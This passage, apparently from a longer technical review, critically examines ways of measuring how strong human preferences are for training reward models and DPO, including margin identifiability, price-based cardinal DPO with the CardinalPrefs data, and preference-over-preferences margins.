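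If annotators graded so well that every margin was exactly proportional to the true gap in reward, the rewards could be rescaled so that their differences equalled the margins, and the scale could not be determined. The method therefore needs margins that no single set of rewards can match exactly. One way to get them is for the same pair to receive two different grades, which in practice probably means that annotators disagreed or made a mistake.

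Real datasets rarely meet the condition. No prompt in HelpSteer2 does, because all but one of the 6,765 prompts have a single pair of responses. In HelpSteer3, 97% of prompts have only one distinct pair, and only 12 prompts meet the condition. Of these, 11 repeat a pair with different grades, and one has comparisons that form a loop like the one between A, B and C.

The theorem also assumes that the margins are known amounts of reward. If a developer doubles all the margins, the same values of t imply that the noise scale and the reward gaps are twice as large. The noise estimate is therefore only as meaningful as the numbers the developer assigned to the grades.

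### Annotators who use the scale differently

Comparing grades across prompts also requires annotators to use the scale the same way. *Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) reviews research showing that judges interpret rating scales differently and that rankings have been more valid than absolute ratings in areas such as job performance. Rankings, however, can force people to make distinctions they don't perceive.

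The low agreement on raw HelpSteer2 grades could be because annotators used the scale differently, but they may also have disagreed about which response was better. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would need many judgements from each annotator and a record of who made each one.

Pearce and Erosheva propose a model for judges who both rate and rank the same items. Each item has a quality between 0 and 1 that determines its average rating. The probability that a judge ranks A above B is

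σ( θ × (quality of A − quality of B) ),

where θ measures how strongly judges agree. At a quality difference of 0.1, A ranks higher 73% of the time if θ is 10 and 98% of the time if θ is 40. Without ratings, only the product of θ and the quality difference would matter, and the two couldn't be told apart. The ratings fix the quality scale and so determine θ.

The model also allows for several groups of judges with different opinions, so it can describe both the typo and the political answers. If the corrected text has a quality advantage of 0.02 and θ is 195, 98% of judges still rank it higher. For the political question, a group containing 70% of judges rates A much higher in quality, while the other 30% rate B much higher. The model therefore has separate parameters for strength, agreement and division.

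However, the separation depends on the ratings, and the model assumes that all judges within a group use the rating scale in the same way. It also estimates a quality for each item, whereas a reward model has to predict the quality of new responses. A developer could use a network to predict the qualities, but would still need both ratings and comparisons from the annotators.

### Asking annotators for a price

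Money is a scale that people already know. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) ask annotators for the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They argue that developers need such answers because choices alone can't always identify the best language model.

The proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, and model 2 writes the better poem. Two developers agree on which medical answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers model 2. They make the same choices between responses, so a training algorithm receives the same data from both and selects the same model, even though one of them prefers the other model.

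The argument rests on several premises, and each limits what follows from it.

Noiseless labels record only which response to a prompt is better. Real choices are noisy, and if the noise were equally large on every prompt, enough repeated choices would also show which improvement matters more. But Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose a response is a poor guide to how much the choice matters, since nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical advice. They also point out that real datasets seldom repeat a comparison.

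No available model is best on both prompts. If one were, plain choices would be enough to find it. As evidence that such trade-offs occur, the researchers report that the loss on 27% of 100 validation examples was higher at the end of DPO training than at the start. Mislabelled pairs or poor generalization may have caused some of those increases without any trade-off.

The theorem requires the algorithm to succeed for every possible developer. It therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that plain choices usually select a bad model.

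The argument assumes a single set of preferences to satisfy, which Whitfill and Slocum take to be the developer's. It therefore doesn't address how to combine people's views when they disagree, as they do about the political answers.

The proposed alternative trains the reward gap d to match the stated price w by minimizing (d − w)². Unlike a margin loss, this narrows the gap when it exceeds w. The DPO version, cardinal DPO, replaces the rewards with scaled log-probability ratios. Given unlimited data covering every response, a reward trained this way provably always selects the developer's preferred model.

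That guarantee assumes that stated prices are accurate, that a dollar always has the same value, and that the developer's preferences obey four axioms. Under these axioms, the value of a model is a sum over prompts, so an improvement on one prompt is worth the same whatever the model does on the others. They also rule out a developer who would refuse to accept one dangerous medical answer in exchange for any number of better poems.

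When annotators state prices, the reward gap is an amount of money instead of the log-odds of a choice. With several annotators, the squared loss fits their average price, counting payments for B as negative. Suppose everyone would pay $0.10 for the preferred version in the typo example and $5 for the preferred political answer. The table shows how often the ideal language model would generate A with β = 1 if the reference model is equally likely to produce either response.

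| | Corrected typo | Political answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry gap | 3.89 | 0.85 |
| Share of A | 98% | 70% |
| Average price | 0.096 | 2.00 |
| Share of A | 52% | 88% |

With prices as the reward, the language model leaves the typo in almost half the time and gives the 70% majority's answer to the political question more than 70% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the corrected version's share to 72% but makes the political answer almost completely one-sided. If the 30% minority would pay $15 instead of $5, the average becomes −$1 and the language model favours B. With real money, people who can afford to pay more would have more influence.

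### The CardinalPrefs experiments

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 prices from five annotators on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and released them as CardinalPrefs. The annotators reported that giving a price made each judgement take about 6% to 10% longer. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review which found that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly, but that research concerned other kinds of goods.

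The numbers in the dataset don't all come from the same question. Some annotators named a price, while others compared each improvement with a reference improvement worth 1. In a small check, annotators' judgements matched about 67% of the time. The training data contain only one annotator's judgement of each pair, so we can't tell from them whether two people would have named similar prices.

The researchers divide each annotator's prices by that annotator's standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This works well if everyone labels a similar mix of prompts. But suppose one annotator labels mostly medical questions and names large prices, while another labels mostly poems and names small ones. The rescaling makes their typical prices equal and removes the difference in importance that the method was meant to capture.

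The most direct experiment used two models that gave different answers to only three prompts. Annotators chose between the answers, gave prices, and then said which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO selected a model the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. Cardinal DPO was right in 44 of these and ordinary DPO in 16, which adds up to more than 48 because both count as right when the annotator had no preference.

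This shows that prices contain information that plain choices lack. But the test was favourable to prices, because the same people supplied both the prices and the overall preference, and they could form the overall preference by roughly adding up the prices. The researchers had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have inflated the difference.

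They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on simulated labels from a reward model. Cardinal DPO, which used the exact reward gaps, achieved 50% more average reward than ordinary DPO, which used only their signs. Prices stated by people would be much noisier than these simulated gaps.

With the human prices, the advantage was less clear:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
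| Preferred response scored higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Results were better on differences people valued highly and worse on style, as the method should produce. But both models were barely better than chance at ordering held-out pairs, and the results depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO ordered 65% of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50%, while at β = 0.25 both ordered only 34% correctly. The paper gives no error bars for these figures. The reported 55% increase in Arena-Hard wins is a gain of 2.1 percentage points.

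### Comparing two preferences

The impossibility proof covers choices between two responses to the same prompt. It doesn't cover choices between two improvements on different prompts, such as correcting a drug dose and polishing a poem. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) collects judgements of this second kind. If A is better than B and C is better than D, the annotator says which preference is stronger.

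Annotators answer the question without using a numerical scale. A strict annotator and a generous one can give the same answer, because each applies their own standard to both preferences. Chittepu and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators who agreed on which response was better still gave inconsistent scores. They adapt the idea of comparing preferences from MACBETH, a decision analysis method that builds a numerical scale from judgements about differences.

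The loss uses the gap of the weaker pair as a margin for the stronger one:

loss = −log σ( d_strong − d_weak )

Training treats d_weak as a fixed number at each step, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep the margin stable, the researchers compute it with a slowly updated copy of the language model and limit it to between 0 and 10.

This loss only widens the gap for a single pair. Suppose two preferences are equally strong, so annotators call each one stronger half the time. When the gaps are equal, each label pushes up the gap of the pair it marks as stronger with a force of 0.5 and leaves the other gap unchanged. Both gaps keep growing, even past the limit of 10. The labels influence which gaps are larger, but the overall size of the gaps depends on the limit and on how long training lasts.

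How the developer forms the comparisons also matters, because only the stronger preference in each comparison affects training. Chittepu and colleagues used twice as many comparisons as preferences, so under random pairing each preference appears in four comparisons on average. A preference stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one in 3.6 of them, compared with 0.4 for a preference stronger than only 10% of the others, so random pairing also gives strong preferences more weight. An alternative called iterative sampling makes every preference the stronger one equally often.

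The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, deriving the comparisons from scores that language models had assigned in that dataset. They then used UltraRM, a reward model trained on the same dataset, to compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Training method | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
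|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | | 11.7% |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score differences as margins | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score differences as weights | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

Iterative sampling gave by far the best test accuracy because it improved results on weak preferences, but it did worse on strong ones. Random pairing did best on the other three measures, including win rate, where it led score-based margins by only 1.1 points, about the size of the uncertainty in each figure. The uniform margin of 1 serves as a control because it contains no information about strength, and it still beat ordinary DPO 54.9% of the time.

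In a test with 7,500 preferences, the model trained on four comparisons per preference had a reported win rate of 77%, against 60% for score-based margins. But it trained on four times as many examples as the score-based model. With one comparison per preference, and so the same number of examples, the win rate was 57%, slightly below that of score-based margins.

A noise test also raises doubts about how much the strength labels contribute. Chittepu and colleagues flipped labels more often when two preferences had similar strengths. At the highest noise level, a comparison between preferences whose score gaps differed by 2 points kept its correct label only 53% of the time. Yet the win rate with random pairing was 59%, compared with 56% at the lowest noise level. They interpret this as robustness to noise, but with noisy labels the method may work mainly as a general margin, since these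 win rates are close to the 54.9% for a margin of 1. In a separate test, flipping labels uniformly at random lowered the win rate, so accurate labels probably help somewhat.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. The model trained on those answers beat ordinary DPO 62.2% of the time, while the model trained with score-based margins did so 56.9% of the time. On AlpacaEval, the two methods scored 11.1% and 10.4%, with overlapping intervals.

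None of these experiments tested the question on people. A person would have to read four responses to give one answer, whereas a price or grade takes little extra time once the annotator has read a pair. The word "stronger" could also lead some annotators to pick the preference they are surer of, which would confuse strength with confidence again. The question assumes that the annotator shares both preferences. Someone in the 30% who prefer the other political answer can't sensibly say whether the majority's preference is stronger than the preference for correcting a typo.
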